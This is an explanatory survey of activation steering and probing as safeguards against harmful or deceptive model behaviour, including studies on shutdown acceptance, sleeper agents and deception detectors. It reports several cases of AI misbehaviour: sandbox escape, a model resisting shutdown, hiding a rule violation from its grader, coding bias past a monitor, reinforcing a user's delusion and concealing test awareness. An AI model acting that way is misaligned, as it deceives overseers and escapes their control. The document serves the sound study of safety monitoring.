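CAST applies the same vector whenever its gate is open. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, replaced both the gate and the vector with a matrix Δ, so that the push depends on the activation:

h′ = h + λΔh

They wanted Δh to be close to zero for harmless prompts and close to a refusal direction r for harmful ones. For the first aim, they used the null space of the harmless activations, which is the set of directions in which those activations have no component. Suppose every harmless activation has the form (a, b, 0). A matrix P that keeps only the third number turns all of them into (0, 0, 0), and multiplying by another matrix still gives zero. A harmful activation of (2, 1, 3) becomes (0, 0, 3), and they can train a second matrix, Δ̃, to map this to r. The combined matrix is Δ = Δ̃P. An activation of (2, 1, 1) would then receive a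 third of r, so the push grows in proportion to the third number and there is no threshold to set.

With the harmful activations as the columns of a matrix H_m, and R holding a copy of r for each one, Δ̃ minimises

‖Δ̃PH_m − R‖ + α‖Δ̃P‖

The second term discourages large matrices, which would fit the examples too closely. Real activations rarely leave a direction completely unused, so the researchers treated the least-used directions as unused. Harmless prompts therefore still receive a small push. The mathematical guarantee also covers only harmless activations like those in the sample used to find P.

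The researchers applied seven kinds of jailbreak to 100 harmful questions on each of three open models. They also measured how many maths word problems the models could still solve.

| Model | Attacks resisted: no steering / CAST / AlphaSteer | Maths problems solved: no steering / CAST / AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% / 80.6% / 91.9% | 81% / 0% / 84% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20.6% / 67.3% / 97.3% | 96% / 0% / 95% |
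| Gemma 2 9B | 24.7% / 73.0% / 98.2% | 79% / 0% / 79% |

Adding the refusal vector to every prompt stopped even more attacks, including 100% of those on Llama, but Llama then answered only 4% of the safe questions in a test of excessive refusal. AlphaSteer gave most of this protection, and Llama still answered 91% of the safe questions. AlphaSteer did worst against one kind of jailbreak on Llama, stopping 63% of attacks.

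CAST's zeros on the maths problems are hard to reconcile with Lee and colleagues' own test, in which the models refused only 2% to 6% of harmless prompts. Sheng and colleagues think CAST's gate mistook the maths problems for malicious prompts. If so, the false positive rate on everyday instructions was no guide to the rate on maths problems. The test of excessive refusal did not show the problem either, since the models with CAST still answered 76% to 94% of its safe questions. However, the zeros come from a rival team's set-up of CAST, and different thresholds or strengths might have avoided them.

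A later study, *GAPS*, suggests that the failure is not inherent in the method. The study used CAST to reduce toxic language in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. At a suitable strength, the average probability the model assigned to the correct answer on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell only from 0.586 to 0.570.

A steering vector changes every number in the activation, including those that have nothing to do with the unwanted behaviour, so GAPS adds two gates for each number. One gate is fixed in advance and keeps only the numbers whose values reliably differ between examples of wanted and unwanted text. The difference is measured as the probability that a random unwanted example has a higher value than a random wanted one. A probability of 0.5 means the number carries no information. With 700 examples of each kind, the gate keeps numbers whose probability is below about 0.39 or above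 about 0.61.

The other gate checks at each step whether a number currently has a value typical of the unwanted behaviour. It models the wanted and unwanted values as two bell curves and steers only if the current value is more likely under the unwanted one. If the curves are equally wide and centred on 0 and 4, the gate steers a value of 3 but leaves a value of 1 alone. The full rule is

h′ = h + α g(h) (m_sep ⊙ m_post(h)) ⊙ v

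Here m_sep and m_post are the two lists of zeros and ones, and ⊙ multiplies lists number by number. Suppose h is (3, 4, 0), αv is (−1, −2, −1), and g is 1. If m_sep is (1, 1, 0) and m_post is (0, 1, 1), only the middle number of αv passes both gates and is added to h, so h becomes (3, 2, 0).

The researchers added these gates to CAST and to DSAS, a method that scales the push by a probe's output instead of switching it on or off. They gave the models prompts that tend to draw out toxic text and had a classifier judge ten continuations of each prompt. To compare the methods fairly, they limited each one's loss of ability to 3% on MMLU and 5% on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text.

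| Gemma 3 4B | Toxic continuations |
|---|---|
| No steering | 6.52% |
| CAST | 3.70% |
| CAST with GAPS | 2.14% |
| DSAS | 3.52% |
| DSAS with GAPS | 0.48% |

Most of the improvement came from checking the current value. Used alone with DSAS, the gate that checks which numbers are carrying the behaviour at the time reduced toxicity to 1.26%, while the fixed gate, which selects numbers that can carry it, reduced toxicity to 2.06%. Each figure is the best result from a range of strengths, which makes all the methods look somewhat better than they are.

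Suppressing a chosen subject was much harder. The researchers tried to stop the models from mentioning each of seven everyday concepts, such as babies, books and clouds. Even with GAPS, mentions remained at 49% to 61% of their original level, depending on the model and the method. Success with one behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the same rule will suppress another. The models in these tests were also only continuing text from prompts that pushed them towards toxic language, not pursuing a goal.

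### Keeping a direction within bounds

The best evidence for capping comes from Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*. They asked three open models to play 275 roles, such as an editor, a ghost and a hive, and recorded the activations. The axis is the average activation when a model answers as its usual assistant self, minus the average when it is fully playing a role. A high projection means the model is behaving like the assistant. The researchers wanted to stop that projection from falling too low, so their rule sets a floor instead of a ceiling:

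h′ = h − min(h · v − τ, 0)v

With v = (0, 1, 0) and a floor of 5, the activation (3, 4, 0) becomes (3, 5, 0), while (3, 6, 0) doesn't change. The researchers call this activation capping, even though it sets a floor.

The researchers tried several floors and ranges of layers and chose the ones that best balanced safety against ability. They set the floor at the 25th percentile of the projections in their data and applied it at layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. In tests with jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt a harmful persona, capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% with no overall loss on four tests of ability. Without capping, these jailbreaks succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time. The reduction is relative, so if 80 attacks in 100 had succeeded before, about 32 would still succeed.

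Capping also helped when nobody was attacking the model. In long conversations about emotional difficulties or AI consciousness, the models tended to drift away from the assistant end of the axis. In one simulated conversation, Qwen encouraged a user's growing belief that they had discovered a new theory of AI sentience, even after the user said their family was worried. When Lu and colleagues replayed the same messages with capping, Qwen responded more cautiously and did not reinforce the delusion. The model failed here without a malicious user, but it showed no sign of working against its overseers.

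The axis measures how far a model is from the assistant persona, which is only an indirect measure of harm. A model playing an angel and one playing a demon are about equally far from the assistant, although the demon gives more harmful answers. Across many roles, a model's position on the axis correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with its later rate of harmful answers. Capping keeps the model in the assistant character, so the protection depends on how that character behaves. An adversarial model that behaved like a polite, competent assistant while sabotaging its work might never cross the floor.

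A limit that suits one kind of traffic may also be wrong for another. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, measured where Qwen 3 32B's normal assistant state lies in 31 languages. Only the English average was above the floor that Lu and colleagues had set using English. Capping would therefore alter the model's normal state in the other 30 languages, generally most in those with the least text on the web.

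The direction transferred across languages better than the threshold did. In tests on nine languages with a persona-based jailbreak, steering towards the assistant reduced clearly harmful answers from 51% to 23%. At most steering strengths, Yoo and colleagues found no significant difference between a direction from the user's own language and the English one. A developer could probably use one direction for all languages and set a separate threshold for each.

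### Clamping a feature

In *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) tried a rule that monitors some features and changes a different one. In Gemma 2 2B, they looked for features that were often active on text related to bioweapons but rarely on harmless biology. If any of ten such features exceeded 0.05, the rule set a feature automatically labelled "refusal" to −500. The rule needed a threshold slightly above zero because many features are seldom exactly zero and would otherwise trigger it too often.

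On multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge, the model's accuracy fell from 58.6% to 27.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. On general subjects, it fell from 57.1% to 53.5%. An existing method that retrains the model reduced accuracy on the biology questions only to 31.5%, but did not reduce it on the general subjects.

The rule seems to have disrupted the model's computation whenever the dangerous subject came up, without making the model refuse. The encoder never produces negative strengths, so −500 is far outside the feature's normal range, and the minus sign pushes the activation away from the refusal direction. In a small test with adversarial prompts, the model produced gibberish. That may be good enough against a user who wants dangerous knowledge, but it would be a poor outcome for an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks through a series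 of actions), which could take unpredictable steps once the rule had fired.

Results on steering with features more generally have been mixed. In 2025, the AxBench benchmark suggested that sparse autoencoders steered worse than simple baselines. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) offers a partial rebuttal, arguing that sparse autoencoders can outperform those baselines. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested setting features related to hazards to their average strength in correctly recognised cases, or to twice that. It concludes that such methods could not correct a model's errors, even though the model represented the relevant information almost perfectly.

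### Steering a model to accept shutdown

Only one of these experiments tests behaviour that would matter in an adversarial model. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* gives a very small model scenarios in which someone is about to shut down the model or another process. The model only picks a letter, A or B, to either accept the shutdown (STOP) or leave the process running (KEEP), and there is no real process to stop.

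The study does not compare two sets of activations to find its direction. It asks how a small change in the activation at layer 10 would alter the model's preference for KEEP over STOP. If z_KEEP and z_STOP are the scores of the two answers, the direction is the average gradient

v = average of ∇_h (z_KEEP − z_STOP)

scaled to length one. The gradient points the way that raises the preference for KEEP fastest, so the rule moves the activation in the opposite direction:

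h′ = h − a‖h‖v

The strength a ranges from 0.01 to 0.20. At the highest setting, the push is a fifth as long as the activation itself.

The system uses the weakest of five steering strengths that changes the preferred answer from KEEP to STOP and leaves enough probability on A and B together. This test guards against steering that merely confuses the model, but if none of the strengths passes, the system sends the original answer.

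The final test had 96 shutdown scenarios, each asked twice with the order of the two answers swapped, for a total of 192 questions. Without steering, the model chose KEEP on 116 of them. The detector recognised the scenario in 84 of those cases and missed the other 32. Steering changed only 2 of the 84 answers, so the rule corrected about 1.7% of the KEEP answers. Steering was so weak that a perfect detector would have helped very little.

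Both changes occurred in scenarios about shutting down the model itself. In each case, the model had already chosen STOP when the answers appeared in the other order, so the push only changed an answer on which the model was inconsistent. One limitation stated in the study is that no other direction was given the same five attempts, so two changes in 84 could partly reflect the number of tries.

The detector fired on 8 of 96 unrelated scenarios, but no answers changed there. This is weaker evidence of precision than it appears, because the rule accepts only a change from KEEP to STOP, and the unrelated tasks have no such answers. The experiment does show that a detector and a guard can both fire while the behaviour they target continues almost unchanged. If detection had instead stopped the model and called a person, all 84 detected cases would have counted as successes.

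### A changed answer and a changed computation

The formulas alone do not show that steering suppresses the process behind an unwanted answer, even when it changes that answer. Removing a component guarantees only that h′ · v is zero at one layer and one token. Later layers can rebuild the component from the rest of the activation or from other tokens. Lu and colleagues had to cap several adjacent layers at once to get a useful effect.

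In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested the difference. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a series of moves and write down the current state after each one. Part of the state is a hidden bit, 0 or 1, that depends on the order of the moves. They then changed the model's internal representation of that bit without changing the written text.

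The model's answer after the next move shows whether the edit changed the state. Suppose the researchers change the bit from 1 to 0 and the next move flips it. The model should answer 1 if it works from the edited value, but 0 if the edit merely pushed it towards answering 0. In the two versions of the task, the model's next answer followed from the edited state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for edits of the same kind in random directions. The answer also changed accordingly when the researchers changed the next move, so in this case the edit had altered the state the model was computing from.

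Ordinary steering failed a similar test. A steering vector built for the same task produced the desired next state on 64% of new examples, not far behind the direct edit. Yet only 6% to 13% of the vector's squared length lay in the part of the activation that held the state. Someone who saw only the answers could not have told how different the two interventions were.

They then tested two language tasks, changing verbs from present to past tense in a Qwen model and translating English into Spanish in a Llama model. Each prompt contained ten examples. In one version the examples were correct, and in the other the researchers shuffled the answers so that the model could no longer follow the pattern. A steering vector could restore the right behaviour on the shuffled prompts. If it did so by recreating the model's natural state, then copying the activation from the correct prompt to the same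 place should also work, and so should a steering vector about as large as the natural difference between the two prompts' activations.

Neither intervention worked. The table shows each intervention's improvement as a share of the improvement from copying the correct activations at the same layer and every later one.

| Intervention on the shuffled prompt | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the correct activation at one layer | 1.4% | −1.5% |
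| Add the steering vector at natural size | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Add the steering vector at full size | 54% | 82% |

At full size, the vector was 77 times as long as the typical natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama, so it produced the right answer by moving the activation much further than the model's own processing does. In Qwen, three other vectors of the same length, built from related data, worked at least as well as the intended one, at 61% to 67%. In Llama, the alternatives did almost nothing or made the results worse. Testing only the intended direction would not reveal this difference between the models.

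The researchers also added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. Subtracting it early eliminated the task-specific effect, so the vector had not quickly established a new state that the model could maintain without it.

These results cover one harmless task and one layer in each model, which the researchers chose because steering worked well there. The steering also adds a behaviour instead of suppressing one. The results show that even a large and reliable change in a model's answer is not enough evidence of suppression, but they do not show that refusal vectors or caps fail to suppress a harmful computation.

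How much this matters depends on the adversary. A malicious user gets only what the model writes, so if steering replaces instructions for a weapon with a refusal, the safeguard has worked, whatever remains in the activations. If the model itself is the adversary, what it does next matters too. For example, if a model intends to plant a flaw in some software and the trigger fires as it writes the relevant line, steering may produce a safe line but leave the intention in place. The model could then try again in another file where the trigger doesn't fire.

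The state-tracking experiment suggests how to test for this. After the intervention, the testers would switch the steering off, give the model a new opportunity for the same misconduct, and see whether its behaviour reflects a changed aim or the original one. They would also try other vectors of the same length to find out whether the chosen direction matters. The evidence on CAST, AlphaSteer, GAPS and the shutdown rule concerns the answers models gave while the rule was active, and those models had no hidden aim and no training in resisting steering. Stopping the model avoids the problem for the current run, since a halted computation can't continue out of sight, but it doesn't change what the model will try to do the next time someone starts it.

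## Can a trigger detect a model's own bad intent?

Most people would agree that a request for help making a nerve agent is harmful, so researchers can label such requests and train a detector on them. A model's intent is much harder to label. A false answer reads the same whether the model was mistaken, playing a part or trying to mislead someone. To label the answer, a researcher has to decide what the model believed and what it was trying to achieve, and there is no agreed method for deciding either.

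Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, consider the lack of trustworthy test cases the main bottleneck in research on deception detectors. They focus on strategic deception, in which an AI systematically tries to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome. An adversarial model that hid its aims from its overseers would be doing this.

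Wrong labels in a test can make a poor detector score higher than a good one. Suppose a test contains 100 transcripts labelled as deceptive, but in 40 of them the model was only acting out a story. A perfect deception detector would fire only on the other 60, so its measured true positive rate would be 60%. A detector that fired whenever the model said something untrue, even in a story, would score 100%.

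In late 2025, Smith and colleagues thought it quite possible that models did not yet deceive strategically in natural settings, which would leave researchers no real cases to label. Even when something suspicious does happen, there may be nobody reading the activations. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the outside investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and could not query the main model involved. As far as the published reports show, nobody read the model's internals during the incident, so probe researchers got no training or test data from one of the most serious natural examples to date.

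### Probes for planted misbehaviour

The best-known early result on model organisms is from 2024, when Anthropic tested probes on its "sleeper agents". These models behave normally until a particular cue appears in the prompt and then write vulnerable code or insult the user.

The probes needed no examples of the cue or of the bad behaviour. The researchers took a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", paired it with the answers "yes" and "no", and used the difference between the two sets of activations as a direction. Scores along this direction separated prompts that would set off the bad behaviour from those that would not, with an AUROC above 99%. The same generic pairs worked well across several base models, cues and training methods, and for both kinds of misbehaviour.

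AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It summarises performance across all thresholds, so it doesn't show how well a trigger would work at the one threshold a developer has to choose. For example, if 1% of harmless prompts scored above every bad one and the rest scored below, the AUROC would be 99%, but any threshold that caught a bad prompt would have a false positive rate of at least 1%. The AUROC would also be 99% if 1% of bad prompts scored below every harmless one and the rest scored above, but a trigger could then catch 99% of bad prompts with no false positives.

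Anthropic attributed the success to a prominent linear signal in the sleeper agents' activations that indicates whether the prompt will trigger the bad behaviour. Such a signal could help find planted backdoors. It is less clear what the result means for a model that acquired its aims another way, since the training that planted the behaviour may also have produced the signal. Smith and colleagues go further and interpret the follow-up work on sleeper agents as a sign that these models were acting on a conditioned reflex rather than deceiving strategically. Critics have also disputed whether simple probes generalise to deception that nobody deliberately trained into a model.

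In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, tested linear probes more directly on strategic deception. One of their scenarios casts the model as a trading bot that receives an inside tip, which company policy forbids it to trade on. If the model trades anyway, its boss asks whether it had inside information, giving it an opportunity to lie. The incentive to lie comes from the situation rather than a planted cue, so the scenario is closer to what a safeguard against an adversarial model would have to detect. Smith and colleagues dispute whether it is close enough.

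### What else a deception probe might detect

The first objection draws on the study of animals. A stick insect misleads predators with its body and can't stop doing so. An opossum plays dead when it feels threatened, but it does so by instinct. A poker player who bluffs is the only one of the three deceiving strategically, because the player bluffs for the sake of what an opponent will believe, and would act differently against an opponent with other beliefs.

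It takes experiments to tell whether deceptive behaviour is habitual or planned. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may have learned only that whining opens doors. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, that suggests habit. Researchers can test a language model in the same way, by varying what it is told about its listener and checking whether its deceptive behaviour changes.

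A loan-assessment model from earlier research shows how hard it can be to tell a plan to conceal something from a habit. The model summarised applications, and a second copy of it read the summaries and made the decisions. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured backgrounds in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It might have been planning to conceal something, or it might have picked up a habit of writing harshly about some people. Smith and colleagues would guess it was a habit, given how narrow the training was, but say that nobody could tell without further investigation. The behaviour harms applicants either way, so a developer might well want a trigger for it, but a trigger that worked here would be little evidence that triggers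 can detect plans.

Role-play is a second problem. In one prompt from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote stage directions about its posture and steady voice, then assured the President that all was well. This would count as dishonest under the benchmark. But an author who writes a lying character isn't lying to the reader, so a probe trained on such examples could end up detecting fiction instead of dishonesty.

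Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether each of these prompts was a system prompt they would be likely to see in real use. The larger, newer models found most of the MASK prompts unconvincing, and nearly all the models rated most sets of them far less plausible than prompts from real applications. When asked who had most probably written a given MASK prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro very often named an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer. The question itself may have prompted that suspicion, so this doesn't establish how the models interpreted the scenarios while responding to them.

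The insider-trading scenario has the same weakness. The model is told to be a bot called Alpha with an elaborate persona, and the boss is another character. The model may be deceiving the boss in the story without intending to deceive the person who wrote the prompt.

Even a plainly false statement may not be a lie, because a prompt can change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company, it kept saying so and was very hard to talk out of it. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. With the MASK characters, telling it that it could stop role-playing almost always brought back its real identity. A probe trained with the Qwen answers labelled as lies would therefore be learning from statements that were, as far as anyone can tell, sincere.

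A model sometimes reveals its intent in its reply. In an early version of one test, which its developers have since toned down, the prompt stated that a correct answer to a multiple-choice biology question would help the user build a weapon, and that the model must reply with a single letter. Gemma 3 27B frequently gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so deliberately to disrupt the user's plan. A model trying to fool the user would hardly have added the explanation, but a researcher who looked only at the letter would have recorded a deception.

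### Working without labels for intent

Smith and colleagues discuss most of the possible replies. One is to detect known falsehoods instead of intent, meaning cases in which the model believes one thing and states another. Examples of these are easier to produce in quantity, and developers could use a detector for them by asking the model follow-up questions about what it did and checking whether the detector fires on the answers. But a known falsehood still depends on what the model believes, so role-play and prompts that change beliefs remain problems. A model can also mislead without saying anything false, as the harsh loan summaries show.

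Another source of labels is the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. If the model writes that it intends to mislead its boss, few people would argue with the label. Smith and colleagues accept such labels as sound for the models of 2025, but worry that any deception the model doesn't write about gets labelled as honest. If a test contained 50 deceptive plans that the model wrote down and 10 that it didn't, a probe that caught all 60 would be marked as raising 10 false alarms. A probe that only recognised talk of lying would get a perfect score, but would add little to an output monitor that reads the same words.

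Researchers choose what to train into a model organism, but they still face the original problem of finding out what the model believes. Fine-tuning shapes what a model does, and may produce only an automatic response rather than a belief. A subtler method trains the model on invented documents that present a false claim as true, in the hope that the model will come to believe it. This works only sometimes, and is less likely to work if the claim is implausible. If the researcher also trains the model to hide the belief, asking the model about it no longer helps.

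The more promising course, to my reading of the evidence so far, would be the one that sets belief aside.

A researcher can usually check whether an agent rewrote the tests it was supposed to pass, whatever the agent intended. Goodfire took this approach to reward hacking and reported in September 2026 that a clear internal signal accompanies the cheating, strong enough for probes to detect in real time. Smith and colleagues recommend such targets as useful and much harder to fake, but warn that researchers may not learn much about strategic deception from success on them.

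A probe trained on simple cases might still work on serious ones. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out, but they argue that nobody can currently test it, and that a developer needs evidence before doing something as costly as pausing a deployment. They also think that a detector with any real signal would be worth having. A weak probe could, for example, serve as the first stage of a cascade, although someone would still have to show that its signal was real.

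To generalise, a probe also needs something inside the model that recurs whenever the model deceives. Smith and colleagues compare deception to the moves of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to let another attack. An opponent can learn to expect these attacks, but the program may have no internal representation of "discovered attack", because it finds each one through a fresh search of possible moves. Deception could likewise be a regular pattern in behaviour with no common internal feature behind it, in which case better labels would not be enough to make a probe work.

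### Turning activations into text

All these probes start from a researcher's guess about what to look for. Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, instead produce a written description of whatever an activation contains. They have two parts, both of which begin as copies of the model under study. A verbaliser receives one activation h and writes a description z. A reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average of

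‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the rebuilt activation. To measure success, the researchers compare this error with the error from always guessing the average activation h̄:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − R(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

If guessing the average gave an error of 10 and the reconstructor's error was 3, the fraction would be 0.7. The trained versions reached 0.6 to 0.8.

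The formula doesn't require the description to be readable, so the verbaliser and reconstructor could develop a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first trained both on summaries written by another Claude model and penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from that starting point. They then paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled them and translated them into French. The reconstructor did only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the meaning of the words.

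This method produced the evidence, mentioned earlier, that Claude Opus 4.6 could recognise tests without saying so. For each transcript, the researchers took 50 random tokens from the model's responses, generated a description for each, and had a grading model look for signs that Opus thought it was being evaluated. A transcript counted as aware if even one description showed such signs. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10, Opus never mentioned being tested in its text.

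This measurement also faces the labelling problem, because nobody can look up what Opus believed. The researchers dealt with this by varying things that should change the belief. Descriptions mentioned testing more often on evaluations than on real traffic. Steering the model towards a representation of being tested raised the measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, awareness fell or stayed the same, though some of the differences were small enough to be noise. Researchers could use this kind of check on deception probes too, since it requires only a prediction about which group should score higher, not a correct label for each transcript.

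Descriptions have also revealed possible misconduct. During training, Claude Mythos Preview was told to complete a task without macros, used one anyway, and added a variable to its script stating that it had not. The descriptions mentioned a grader and using the variable to mislead it, but the model's text contained no such reasoning. In a more controlled test, an AI agent had to diagnose a model organism that researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in its reward system and to hide this. With the descriptions, the agent could find the root cause without seeing any training data, whereas sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

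### From an audit to a trigger

Natural language autoencoders are poorly suited to use as triggers. A trigger has to decide during the run, every time, whereas an auditor can spend hours on one transcript, following up strange descriptions and discarding any that turn out to be wrong. The autoencoder generates about 500 tokens to describe each activation, so reading every token of a 1,000-token reply would take half a million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read every token of even a single transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

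Reading only a sample of tokens takes less compute but can miss a brief signal. If 20 tokens in a reply of 4,000 carried the signal, a random sample of 50 would miss all of them about 78% of the time. Something like this happened in a test of whether Opus would blackmail an engineer. The model's text mentioned being tested more often than the descriptions of sampled tokens did, apparently because the sample seldom included the relevant passage. Even the descriptions of tokens right next to the model's statement that it was being tested gave no sign that it was aware of this.

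The descriptions also include made-up details. One description of a text on Korean historical records named a source that the text never mentioned. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur over neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, but this helps a patient reader more than an automatic rule. The awareness measure also can't be read as a probability. It flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations, so it had responded to the topic rather than to the model's state of mind.

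Another case shows how a rule that fired on descriptions of deception might go wrong. The researchers gave Opus a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where Opus gave its answer. The researchers concluded that Opus had noticed the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive. A trigger would have fired as Opus answered, even though it had no apparent plan to deceive.

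To build a trigger from this method, a developer would need a reader that takes much less compute and a score with a known error rate at a chosen threshold. The developer could use the descriptions offline to find suspicious cases, confirm them by other means, and train an ordinary probe on the confirmed activations. Another candidate for the reader is the J++ lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present as an early result in *Circuits Updates*. It multiplies a layer's activation by a single matrix to read out the concepts the model represents there, and it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions. With either approach, the developer would still need to find a feature that justifies suppressing the model's behaviour. Recognising a test would not be enough, because a model can do that and still behave well.

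### Two laboratories' judgements

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already lowered its ambitions by the end of 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) described moving away from fully reverse-engineering models and towards problems on which researchers can measure progress now. They advise trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing, steering and reading the chain of thought, and inventing new ones only when those fail. In a passage that Henry quotes, they also wrote that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", meaning those of large models acting over long stretches in complicated environments. An adversarial model would probably do its damage in those conditions.

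*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) uses an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its motivating example. When Anthropic steered the model away from recognising that it was being tested, the model's measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to roughly 8%. Nanda concludes that simple steering was more effective than more complex methods. The steering was valuable because it exposed misbehaviour that an ordinary test would have missed, but recognising bad intent in live traffic is a different task.

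Anthropic's interpretability team has since made a similar shift, from aiming mainly at a full understanding of how models work to favouring work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, December 3, 2026). One of its main priorities is catching misalignment that a model doesn't put into words, and Lindsey wants activation-based monitors improved, evaluated and deployed. This is urgent because newer models, including Claude Mythos 5.2, can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

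Both teams think that reading activations is useful today, and Anthropic's team has more ambitious plans for using it on live models. But the labels needed to check the probes are still missing. If models continue to write down less of their reasoning, the chain of thought will become a poorer source of those labels just as developers come to depend more on the probes.

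## How does reading activations compare with reading outputs?

An output monitor, usually itself a language model, reads what a human reviewer would read: the user's request, the model's reply, any written reasoning and, for an agent, the commands it issued and their results. A probe uses the internal numbers the guarded model computed while producing that text. The best evidence comparing them comes from four studies that ran both on the same requests. In two of them, the text monitor reads only the user's prompt, so it is not strictly an output monitor, but the trade-off is much the same because a separate model still has to read the text.

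### What each can detect

Most of the information in a model's activations never appears in its output. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, uses 4,096 numbers at its last layer to choose a single token. This is the main argument for reading activations, but a probe recovers very little of that information. It typically gives one score for one concept chosen beforehand, and McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) warn in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* that this leaves blind spots for risks nobody thought of. A developer who uses a language model to monitor outputs can describe a new kind of misconduct in a sentence and start looking for it the same day.

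A text monitor can also catch harm that the guarded model doesn't recognise. Suppose a coding agent confuses two folders and deletes a customer's database. If the model represents this as a routine clean-up, a probe for harmful intent has nothing to detect, but a monitor that reads the command and the folder's contents might catch the mistake. A text monitor has little evidence, however, when a model recognises something and doesn't mention it, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with some of its tests.

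Nobody knows how common the second case is among the behaviours that matter most. McKenzie and colleagues leave open whether some dangerous states can be detected only from activations. *Breaking Bad* (2026), a study of the internal states that precede reward hacking, cites the Goodfire team's work as evidence that probes can catch cheating that monitors of written reasoning miss.

*Rogue AI agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeats an older objection to interpretability research: even if people can read something inside a model, doing so may not make anyone safer than a simpler check on behaviour would. Researchers therefore need to compare a probe with a good text monitor, not just with no monitor.

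### When each can act

A probe can score a prompt as soon as the model has finished reading it, before the reply begins, whereas an output monitor has to wait for some output. During the reply, a probe can score each token as the model produces it, but a separate classifier needs at least one pass through its own layers first. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues count this as an advantage for probes in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 Anthropic study. They also note that the advantage largely disappears for prompts, because a small separate classifier can read the prompt in parallel with the main model without delaying the reply.

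The difference in timing matters most when text goes straight to a user, because it can't be withdrawn once the user has seen it. With an agent, the system can hold each command until an output monitor has checked it, so the output monitor can also prevent harm if the developer accepts the delay. Probes have a clearer advantage when the planned response is to steer the model, because a probe can trigger steering in time to affect the same token that set it off.

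### Cheap monitors

Running a second language model over all traffic is expensive. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimate that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to filter requests to the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the system's running cost. A probe avoids most of this cost because it reads activations that the guarded model has already computed.

To measure how much accuracy is lost in exchange for the saving, the researchers trained several kinds of detector on about 70,000 machine-written prompts, half of them seeking information about biological weapons. The baselines were four smaller models from the same family as the guarded model, which cost roughly 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much to run. The test set had about 6,500 harmful prompts, including real attempts by human testers to break an earlier safeguard. The researchers scored each detector with a version of AUROC that covers only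 false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, because a detector with a higher rate is of little use on its own. The range below 1% gets half of the total weight.

A probe that takes the maximum of a moving average over tokens performed between the 2% model and the 9% model. The researchers estimate that it uses about 0.1% as much compute as the guarded model, but they call this figure illustrative because the real architecture is confidential. A probe that averaged all the tokens did worse than even the smallest separate model. Some of the apparent weakness of probes therefore comes from how particular probes are designed.

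The researchers also tested a classifier that falls between a probe and a separate monitor. They copied the guarded model's final layer and retrained the copy to judge whether a prompt was harmful. This classifier reuses the earlier layers' computation, so it needs only about 4% of the guarded model's compute under the same illustrative assumptions. It slightly outperformed the separate classifier that needs 25%. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers gave no clear further improvement. One full layer seems to be powerful enough to make good use of what the large model has already computed about the prompt.

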